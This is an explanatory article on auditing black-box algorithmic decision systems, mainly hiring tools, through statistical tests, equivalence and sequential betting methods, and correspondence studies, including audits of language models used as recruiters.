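# Auditing algorithmic decision systems that cannot be opened: testing, statistical inference and documents

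## What it means to audit a decision system from the outside

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system against claims, standards or legal duties set beforehand. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, banks to set credit limits, welfare offices to select benefit claims for investigation, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. The auditor may be a unit inside the organisation, a firm it hires, or a third party such as a regulator or a journalist. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish hired firms from third parties because a contract sets the scope of a hired firm's work, while a third party sometimes works without the organisation's knowledge. Both may have to judge a system without seeing its internal workings.

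In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a job as a warehouse supervisor. Software that the employer rents from a vendor reads her résumé, gives her a score between 0 and 1, and recommends an interview for anyone at 0.5 or above. She scores 0.46, and the email she receives mentions neither the score nor the software.

An outsider can learn nothing from the email alone about why she failed. But if a tester can resubmit the same résumé with only the two-year employment gap filled, and the score rises to 0.55, the tester knows that the gap made her fail, given the rest of her résumé. This explains one decision, but it reveals little about how the software treats gaps in other people's careers and nothing about whether gaps predict how well someone runs a warehouse. Those are questions about the tool, and answering them requires testing many applicants and having some record of how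 people later performed.

The software was also only part of the process that rejected her. The employer chose 0.5 as the cut-off. A recruiter may have read her file and agreed with the recommendation, or may never have opened it. The deployed system includes everything used to make decisions about real people: the model, thresholds, data feeds and human reviewers. An audit that finds no problem in the model alone can miss problems elsewhere in the system.

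### From paired testers to algorithm audits

People used test cases to audit human decisions before they used them to audit software. In field tests for discrimination in housing and jobs, researchers and campaigners sent pairs of people with matching qualifications but different skin colour to the same landlord or employer, then compared how each was treated. They didn't need to know how the landlord or employer had reached the decision.

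In 2013, Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, tested advertising software from the outside. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) recounts that Sweeney examined the Google ads shown with searches for 2,184 racially associated names and found that ads suggesting an arrest record were far more common with Black-sounding names than with white-sounding ones. Sweeney could not tell from these results whether someone had deliberately aimed the ads at those names or internet users had searched for Black names and clicked on arrest sites more often.

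In May 2014 Christian Sandvig and three co-authors presented *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms* at a conference in Seattle. They proposed extending the field-test tradition to the algorithms of online platforms, and kept its term, "audit". *Auditing algorithms*, a later discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, lists the Seattle paper among the sources for its typology of audits.

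### Why the inside stays closed

Companies usually cite trade secrecy as their reason for refusing access, and the law often backs them. California's consumer privacy act, for example, requires some businesses to assess the risks of their data processing but expressly exempts them from disclosing trade secrets. Privacy is another obstacle because training data may consist of real people's records. Access can also create security risks, even if an auditor can only send queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list earlier work in which researchers used a query interface to reverse-engineer characteristics of a model, extract training data from it, or train an imitation of it.

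Hiring tools are often hard to audit in practice because a vendor controls them. The employer in the example rents its tool and may know little more about it than the applicant does. According to DRCF, developers know more about a system than the organisations that deploy it, and those organisations know more than their customers or regulators. An auditor can therefore have the employer's full cooperation and still be unable to inspect the tool, because the employer cannot inspect it either. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, concludes that access rights may have to cover several companies at once.

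A court order or a confidentiality agreement can overcome all of these obstacles, but neither makes a complex system easier to understand. Anyone can read a scorecard with a dozen weights, whereas a neural network is a very long list of numbers, and none of them is a rule for applicants with employment gaps. An auditor who has every number still has to run experiments to learn what they do together.

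### The ladder of access

Auditors commonly describe their position by how much of the system they can access. The lowest level is black-box access, where the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, its code or its training data. A rejected applicant has even less access, since she has one output for one input and no way to try another.

The most limited black-box access gives an auditor only decisions, such as interview or no interview. The next level adds scores. A tester who sees 0.46 instead of "no" can detect influences too small to push anyone across the cut-off, and so needs fewer queries. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a test for unequal selection rates on one model took an average of 191 queries when the auditor saw only decisions, 94 with scores, and 77 with logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its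 scores.

Access to the model itself is a higher level still. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as full access to the system's workings: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the intermediate values it computes for each input, and the ability to retrain it. An auditor with white-box access can search methodically for inputs that make the system fail, while a black-box auditor has to guess more. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is like crash-testing a car, and that having the weights is like crash-testing it and then inspecting every component.

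The last rung consists of training data and development records, including source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. It doesn't fit neatly on a ladder, because a vendor can hand over its test reports without opening the model, and an auditor who has every weight may not know what data produced them. The records also cannot replace the model. Cen and Alur point out that developers can train many different models from the same data, and that these may differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor cannot determine a system's behaviour from these materials alone.

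For that reason Cen and Alur treat black-box access to the trained model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a rigorous one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Cen and Alur accept that the minimum is not always enough. But Cen and Alur go too far when they call black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the auditor tests the same version that scores applicants.

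### Tests, records and documents

Whatever the level of access, an auditor has three kinds of evidence. The first is tests, which show what the system does with a given input. Tests can establish cause, because if the tester changes only the employment gap in a résumé and the score changes, the gap explains the new score. But the auditor picks the inputs, and invented résumés may look little like those of real applicants.

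Records of past decisions instead show what happened to the people the system actually scored. An auditor with a year of the employer's files could find out whether women got fewer interviews than men. Explaining any gap would be harder, because real applicants differ in many ways. The files may also lack the information the auditor most needs, such as applicants' race or any sign of how rejected applicants would have done in the job, in which case the auditor has to infer it.

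Documents, and interviews with the people who wrote them, are evidence of what a system's makers intended, checked and knew. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, where around 2017 one of the objectives behind the news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders could have noticed angrier feeds without learning about the factor of five or that staff had seen the consequences. Intent matters in much of US law, and input-output tests cannot establish it. But a document may describe a safeguard that nobody switched on.

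DRCF divides the field somewhat differently, into governance audits of policies and paperwork, empirical audits of inputs and outputs, and technical audits that look "under the bonnet". Its empirical category covers both tests and records. DRCF notes that an empirical audit can show a problem in the outputs but generally not why it exists or how to fix it.

### Measuring a difference between groups

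Before an auditor can report that a tool treats two groups unequally, someone has to choose a measure, and the common measures can give conflicting results. The table shows 200 invented applicants. The tool gives each one a high or a low score, and the employer interviews everyone with a high score. Suppose we also know who would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
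| High score, interviewed | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable people among them | 40 | 24 |
| Low score, rejected | 50 | 70 |
| Suitable people among them | 10 | 14 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 10 of 50 = 20% | 6 of 62 = 10% |
| **False negative rate** | 10 of 50 = 20% | 14 of 38 = 37% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 30/50, or 0.6. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool selects, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom it rejects. (In criminal justice, the "positive" is usually a prediction of reoffending, so there the false positive is the error that harms the person.) Calibration means that people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable,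 whichever group they belong to. That holds here, since 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are suitable in both groups.

The vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a calibrated tool, while a suitable person in group B runs nearly twice the risk of a wrongful rejection. The conflict does not come from the choice of numbers. Write p for the share of a group that is suitable and v for the share of its high scorers who are suitable. It follows from the definitions that

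false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate).

If v is the same for both groups and p differs, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the tool selects no unsuitable people or no suitable ones. Someone has to decide which equality matters on grounds other than statistics.

Measuring error rates and calibration fully also requires knowing everyone's true outcome, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024) sorts bias tests partly by whether they need this ground truth, and some may be unusable without it. Auditors can calculate selection rates from the decisions and group labels alone, which helps explain why those who audit hiring tools rely on them so heavily.

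The US four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for interpreting impact ratios. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, adopted it with three other agencies in 1978. Under the official text in EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. If the tool had scored ten people in each group and selected five from one and three from the other, the ratio would again be 0.6, but one more interview for the second group would have raised it to 0.8.

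The rule's legal status is now uncertain. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), it also does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, though a later National Law Review article noted that no final rule had yet appeared. New York City requires impact ratios in audits of hiring tools under its own law.

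### Finding a fault and vouching that there is none

In much of the best-known audit work, the auditor picks a suspicion and tests it, and a single well-documented fault counts as success. Sweeney, for example, only had to show that arrest ads appeared beside Black-sounding names often enough to rule out chance, and nobody expected her to certify the rest of Google's advertising.

Assuring applicants that a hiring tool has no important fault is far harder, because the claim covers inputs that nobody tested. If a defect affects one applicant in a thousand, an auditor who tests 100 applicants at random will miss it about nine times in ten, and one who tests 1,000 will still miss it more than a third of the time. Random testing is weakest on rare combinations of traits. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning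 remains biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

Assurance also weakens over time. DRCF notes that developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and the old performance figures are not guaranteed to hold after retraining. A fault found in March remains a fact about the system in March, but finding no faults then may provide very little assurance by June.

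The word "important" also has to be defined. Financial auditors work to published standards and promise only reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence, while trying to limit audit risk, the chance of a wrong conclusion. Auditors of algorithms often have no agreed standard, and in the DRCF's view an audit without one can offer advice but not assurance. At the least, someone has to state in advance how large a disparity would matter, and for which groups.

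Someone must also decide what to presume when the evidence is thin. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, a small, careless audit will usually find no violation, and the tool passes. If the auditor presumes a violation, the tool does not pass on the same thin data, which gives the vendor a reason to want a bigger test.

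## What a limited number of queries can establish

Whether a tool is presumed compliant or noncompliant, an auditor needs a rule for deciding when the data are strong enough to overturn that presumption. Cen and Alur take that rule from hypothesis testing. They define a quantity, g, that must not exceed zero if the tool is compliant. For a limit on unequal selection, g is the gap between two groups' selection rates minus the largest gap the requirement allows. If the gap is 8 percentage points and the requirement allows 5, g is 3 points and the tool violates the requirement. The auditor can only estimate g from a sample of applicants.

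The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is usually that the tool complies. The auditor rejects it only if a compliant tool would rarely produce such a sample. The auditor chooses the threshold for "rarely", called the significance level. At the customary 5%, the auditor will wrongly find a violation in about one in twenty tools that only just comply. The auditor can also miss a real violation. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, so a test with 80% power misses that difference one time in five.

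Cen and Alur's comparison of the null hypothesis to a legal presumption is helpful, but it can mislead readers about what a 5% significance level means. A court wants to know how likely it is that the accused is guilty, whereas the significance level is how often a test flags a tool that complies with the rule. Suppose 100 vendors each submit a tool, and ten of the tools break the rule. Tests with 80% power would flag an average of eight of those ten. At the 5% level, they would also flag an average of 4.5 of the 90 compliant tools, so more than a third of the flagged tools would be compliant.

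New York City's rules for hiring audits require enough past data for a "statistically significant" audit, but they don't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that the requirement makes little sense if the null is compliance, because a test can reject a null but never confirm it. An audit of a compliant tool should not produce a significant result, however much data the auditor collects. This null also gives employers a reason to provide as little data as they can.

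### How many people it takes to see a gap

The standard way to compare two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test. Let a and b be the groups' selection rates in the sample, n the number of people in each group, and m the selection rate for both groups together. Then

z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m)/n).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if the true rates were equal. If they were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so an auditor testing at the two-sided 5% level rejects equality when z is outside that range.

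Among the 200 invented applicants in the earlier table, the employer interviewed 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The z-statistic is 0.20/0.069, or 2.9, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 250 samples. If the employer had interviewed five of ten people in group A and three of ten in group B, the rates and the impact ratio would be the same, but z would be only 0.9, and chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time.

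An auditor can work out beforehand how many people the test needs. Take true selection rates of 50% and 40%, which put the tool exactly on the four-fifths line. The pooled rate is 45%, so the standard error under equal rates is √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55/n), or 0.704/√n, and the observed gap must exceed 1.96 times that. The observed gap itself varies around the true 0.10 with a standard error of √((0.25 + 0.24)/n), or 0.70/√n. For 80% of samples to clear the threshold, the threshold has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors below 0.10. Therefore

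0.10 = (1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.70)/√n,

which gives a √n of about 19.7 and an n of about 388 per group.

With 30 people per group, an auditor would have to observe a gap of about 25 points to call it significant. If the true gap is 10 points, that happens only about 12% of the time. If the sample happens to match the true rates exactly, with 15 interviews in group A and 12 in group B, z is 0.78 and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 15 points in favour of group B to 35 points in favour of group A. The auditor could then accurately report "no significant disparity" even if the tool were badly skewed.

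A statistical test on a small sample usually misses real gaps between groups. Skipping the test and checking only whether the impact ratio is below 0.8 doesn't solve the problem, because this rule of thumb often indicates gaps that don't exist. If the tool selects half of each group and the auditor samples 30 people from each, the ratio in the sample falls below 0.8 almost four times in ten.

Medical researchers have long mistaken a failure to find a difference for proof that there is none. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a methods paper on comparing hospitals, cites a review of 88 study reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

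### Starting from a presumption of violation

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof: the auditor assumes a violation unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. For the four-fifths rule, the null hypothesis becomes that group B's selection rate is at most 0.8 times group A's. (Medical statisticians call a one-directional test like this a non-inferiority test.) If the auditor tests at the one-sided 5% level, a violating tool has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

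Suppose the true rates are 50% and 45%, for an impact ratio of 0.9. The auditor calculates D, group B's observed rate minus 0.8 times group A's. Its true value is 0.45 − 0.40, or 0.05, and its standard error is

√((0.45 × 0.55 + 0.8² × 0.50 × 0.50)/n) = 0.638/√n.

To pass, D must exceed zero by 1.645 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, so 0.05 = 2.487 × 0.638/√n. That makes n about 1,008 per group. The number depends heavily on how far the tool is from the limit:

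| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People per group for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 254 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,008 |
| 50% and 42.5% | 0.85 | about 4,000 |
| 50% and 41% | 0.82 | about 25,000 |

A vendor can prove that its tool is within the limit with a moderate amount of data if the tool is well inside it, but can hardly prove it at all if the tool is barely inside. This suits a regulator that wants vendors to aim well clear of the limit, but it is hard on small employers. With 30 people per group, even a tool that treats both groups identically passes only about one time in five, and an employer with 60 applicants a year would need more than eight years of records to reach 254 per group.

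Many honest audits will neither find a significant gap nor clear the tool. With 388 people per group and true rates of 50% and 45%, an auditor would find a significant gap with the ordinary test 29% of the time and clear the tool with the equivalence test 46% of the time. An auditor who can report only "pass" or "fail" has to decide the remaining cases by presumption. It is better to report the confidence interval and call the result inconclusive.

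### Harms too rare to show up

Comparing selection rates works for harms that happen often. Other faults are rare but serious, such as giving a score of zero to anyone whose name contains an unusual character. An auditor who runs n test cases and sees no failure wants to know how common the failure could still be.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) consider small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They set that chance equal to α, the error the investigator accepts, and solve for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, whose natural logarithm is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n once n passes about 30.

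After 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a defect that affects one applicant in a thousand, at the same confidence level, takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor needs more tests to make the same claim.

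An auditor can also learn little from the bound about small groups in the sample. If 1% of the 3,000 test applicants are deaf, the auditor has only 30 clean results for deaf applicants, and the tool could still be failing nearly one in ten deaf applicants. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for patients of a particular age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and each group needs its own n.

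Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this arithmetic in the early 1990s. Civil aviation demanded fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from some equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what an observer could conclude from flawless running alone. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failure and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

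t₀/(t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 114,000 years.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program can conclude more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers can test a system for 1,000 hours and want a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failing. They essentially have to believe it has that chance before they start testing. A developer's good record justifies only part of that belief. If all ten of its earlier products met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, and a long test without failures raises that confidence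 only modestly.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long direct testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies side by side would still wait, on average, about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

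This argument applies only in part to hiring or credit tools. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a very low failure rate per hour requires a far lower rate per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.14 million years for the flight computer but 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day. They set the slower system aside because it is not what they mean by real-time software, but a hiring tool is much closer to that system than to a flight computer. Three million queries without a given failure would show that it affects fewer than one applicant in a million, and at a tenth of a second each they would take three and a half days.

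Someone still has to decide whether each answer was right. A program can spot a score of zero, but a person has to judge whether 0.46 was a fair score for a particular supervisor. At a minute per case, three million cases take 50,000 hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate and wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubts now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that judges whether an output is correct. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

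### Stopping early without cheating

The tests described so far require the auditor to fix the sample size in advance, because each extra look at the data makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. An auditor who finds a huge gap after 50 people therefore can't stop there and rely on these tests, even though stopping would save money and spare the next applicants.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) simulated an auditor who runs an ordinary test after each batch of data and stops at the first significant result. In a few settings this auditor detected unfair models faster than the other methods did, but flagged fair models more than half the time. The auditor can keep the total chance of flagging a fair model below 5% by halving the significance level with each batch, from 2.5% for the first to 1.25% for the second and so on. This correction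 is safe when the system is stable, but it slows the audit.

Their own method treats the audit as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets that the tool is unfair. In each round the tool decides on one applicant from group A and one from group B. Before seeing the decisions the sceptic picks a stake, λ, between −1 and 1. Her money is then multiplied by

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B),

where Y is 1 for an applicant the tool selects and 0 for one it rejects. With a λ of 0.4, she gains 40% when the tool selects only the applicant from group A, loses 40% when it selects only the one from group B, and otherwise breaks even.

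If the selection rates are equal, the auditor's gains and losses cancel out on average, whatever stakes she picks. In such a fair game, a player who can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying her money by 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check her balance after every applicant and declare a violation when it reaches 20 times its starting value. The risk of a false accusation stays at or below 5% however often she checks.

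When the tool is unfair, her money grows. With true rates of 50% and 30%, a sceptic who knew to stake 0.4 would reach $20 after 70 to 80 pairs on average, whereas a fixed-size z-test needs 93 people per group for 80% power. A real sceptic doesn't know the rates, so Chugg and colleagues have her start with a stake of zero and adjust it based on earlier rounds, which lengthens the wait somewhat. The expected wait grows roughly with one over the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap about quadruples the wait. On data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance, the betting method almost always stopped sooner than other methods with a comparable rate of false alarms.

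The method also copes with several awkward facts about real audits:

- If the rule tolerates a small gap, the sceptic splits her dollar between two games, one for each direction, and wins only when the gap exceeds the tolerance.
- If the auditor's sample over-represents some people, she can reweight them, provided she knows how likely she was to pick each one.
- If a fair model turns unfair after an update and stays that way, the balance eventually climbs. A gap that opens and soon closes may escape notice.

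When the data run out, the auditor may draw a random number between 0 and 1 and still declare a violation if the balance is at least 20 times that number. A final balance of $10 therefore gives an even chance of declaring a violation. This is mathematically valid only once per audit. It is hard to imagine a regulator defending a finding that depended on the draw.

The betting test, as Chugg and colleagues formulate it, can provide evidence that a tool is unfair but can never establish that it is fair. Like a non-significant z-test, a low balance after 500 rounds is compatible both with fairness and with a gap too small to have shown up yet.

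*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* describes a protocol that lets an auditor stop once the evidence supports either verdict. After each query, the auditor finds the violating pair of rates and the compliant pair that best fit the data, then compares how likely each pair makes the data. If the violating pair makes the data 16 times as likely, the verdict is a violation. If the compliant pair makes them 4.75 times as likely, the model passes. The auditor stops without a verdict after 4,000 queries, or sooner if the test cases run out. The two thresholds come from nominal error rates of 5% for accusing a compliant model and 20% for passing a violating one, so passing a model takes much less evidence than accusing it. An auditor whose purpose is assurance would want to require more evidence for a pass than for an accusation.

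The experiments used models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and allowed a difference of up to 5 points between men and women. The table gives results over 20 runs per model for an auditor who sees only the decisions. "High earners" means the test compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000.

| True gap | People compared | Average queries | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
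|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | Everyone | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 9.2 points | Everyone | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 7.5 points | High earners | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2.0 points | High earners | 2,711 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.9 points | High earners | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The protocol detects large violations quickly but usually uses up its query budget on models near the limit. It never passed a violating model in these runs, but there were only 20 runs per model, and the researchers don't claim that the nominal error rates hold exactly. A fixed sample of up to 4,000 people gave the right verdict in at least 95% of runs for every model in the table. For the 7.5-point gap, however, the sample was the entire pool of 3,362 high earners used to compute the correct answer, so the verdict could not have been wrong.

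### Many groups, many tests

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking the results many times does. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a tool with no disparities, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Each characteristic an auditor adds multiplies the number of subgroups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, and adding whether someone is disabled makes 80. If an employer wants separate results for each position, the count multiplies again. Auditors have good reason to check these combinations, because a tool can treat women and older applicants acceptably on average and still treat older women badly. But if 1,200 applicants are spread evenly over 40 subgroups, each subgroup has only 30.

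Impact ratios are especially misleading here because they compare each group with the group that has the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects half of every subgroup in the long run, and an auditor samples 30 people from each of 40 subgroups. By chance, the highest observed selection rate will typically be near 70% and the lowest near 30%. The lowest impact ratio would then be about 0.43, far below four-fifths, even though the tool has no disparity.

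The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. An auditor who compares 39 subgroups with one reference group would test each at about 0.13% instead of 5%. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% with 80% power then needs about 815 people per subgroup instead of 388. The total for all 40 groups is about 32,600 people, compared with 776 for a single comparison between two groups.

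If the burden of proof is reversed and every subgroup must pass its own equivalence test, a tool that violates the rule for older women has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that group. Protecting applicants therefore requires no correction for multiple testing, but a good tool with an 80% chance of passing each of 39 independent tests would pass all of them only about once in 6,000 audits. Someone has to choose, before seeing the results, between much larger samples and a shorter list of the most important groups. An auditor can still search the remaining combinations for possible violations and check any they find on fresh data.

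Repeated audits raise the chance of error in the same way. Ten annual audits of a compliant tool at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data from one audit to the next invalidates the usual guarantees, and that the problem is worse when the number of audits isn't known in advance. Vendors can also exploit repetition. If a tool sits exactly on the legal limit and its vendor quietly commissions 14 independent equivalence tests, the tool will more likely than not pass at least one. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other audits the vendor paid for.

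### What the calculations assume

All of these figures hold only if the system stays the same from the first query to the last. If a vendor retrains the model halfway through, the auditor has measured an average of the old and new versions, not the version now in use. The betting method is a partial exception because it can detect a lasting change for the worse.

They also assume that the auditor knows how the test cases relate to the people the claim is about. The 3/n bound requires independent draws from that population. An auditor who takes ten résumés and makes 300 small variations of each has 3,000 queries, but if the fault depends on page layout, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at the second site from its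 reliability at the first. Similarly, a tool tested on office workers may behave quite differently on people applying to run a warehouse. Reweighting the sample helps only if the auditor knows the make-up of the real applicant pool. Chugg and colleagues allow the auditor to estimate it, but the auditor must then state how wrong the estimate could be, and the test takes longer.

Finally, every calculation assumes that the auditor receives the same output a real applicant would have received. If the vendor can recognise the auditor's queries and send them to a better model, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that model's behaviour, not of the model used on real applicants. Cen and Alur list resistance to manipulation among the problems that their framework leaves open.

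## Tests with made-up applicants and matched inputs

A correspondence test is the written version of a paired field test for discrimination. The auditor invents applicants with equivalent qualifications, varies one signal such as the name, and compares the replies. Because she writes the applications, she can rule out differences in experience as the reason for a gap in replies.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the process that rejected the would-be warehouse supervisor responds to race. She writes résumés with schools, employers and skills that suit the job, and draws up two lists of names, one distinctive of Black Americans and one of white Americans. She chooses at random which list each résumé's name comes from, so that the better résumés don't systematically go to one group. She then applies as a real applicant would and compares the share of each group that gets an interview.

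Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the auditor can conclude that the names caused any gap in outcomes too large to be explained by chance. This conclusion covers only the average effect for these résumés and vacancies at the time of the test, and it does not explain why the names mattered.

A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so researchers who test recruiters send similar résumés and compare averages. With a program that scores each application separately, the auditor can submit the same résumé under both names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of profiles, having language models accept or reject each applicant for a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. In the other pairs, both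 applicants got the same answer, so the gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, measures how far the division is from even, which here is more than 13 standard errors.

### A test of 108 large employers

Kline, Rose and Walters report the largest recent test of real employers in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They chose 108 companies from the Fortune 500 and its subsidiaries, and aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They sent most vacancies eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart. Each pair had one application with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. No two applications to the same firm shared a name, phone number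 or email address. The researchers recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

Across 83,643 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other résumé characteristics. It varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

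Each firm received an average of about 390 applications per racial group, so one firm's results could reliably reveal only a large gap. Kline and colleagues therefore used the results from all 108 firms to help judge each one. They also limited the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accusations that are wrong, whereas a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one wrong accusation. With the rate limited to 5%, they identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants and expected at most about one of those to be innocent. A regulator choosing which firms to investigate may well prefer this standard, even though it gives each firm less protection against a wrong accusation.

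Employers contacted men and women equally often overall, but the gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who pooled the applications would have found no sex discrimination. However, Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only one firm that discriminated against men, a clothing retailer, and none that discriminated against women.

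These tests don't isolate the software's effect. If nobody calls an applicant, a program may have filtered out her application, or a manager may have passed her over after reading her name. Kline and colleagues compared firms that used different outside vendors to run their hiring websites. The racial gap varied little between vendors, so the researchers concluded that screening algorithms probably didn't explain the differences between firms. The algorithms could still discriminate, because the gaps would also be similar if every vendor's tool penalised Black names equally. To measure the software's contribution, an auditor has to query it directly.

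### Language models as recruiters

Outsiders can seldom query a commercial screening tool, but anyone can ask a language model to act as a recruiter. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by replacing names, pronouns and other clues. Eight models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately above white ones. In the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that these differences may come from the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases.

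Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Of the 13 tested models from 2024 or later, seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points after a correction for multiple tests, and none significantly favoured white names. They describe this as a reversal between generations, but their only older model is GPT-3.5, and other researchers have reached different conclusions about it.

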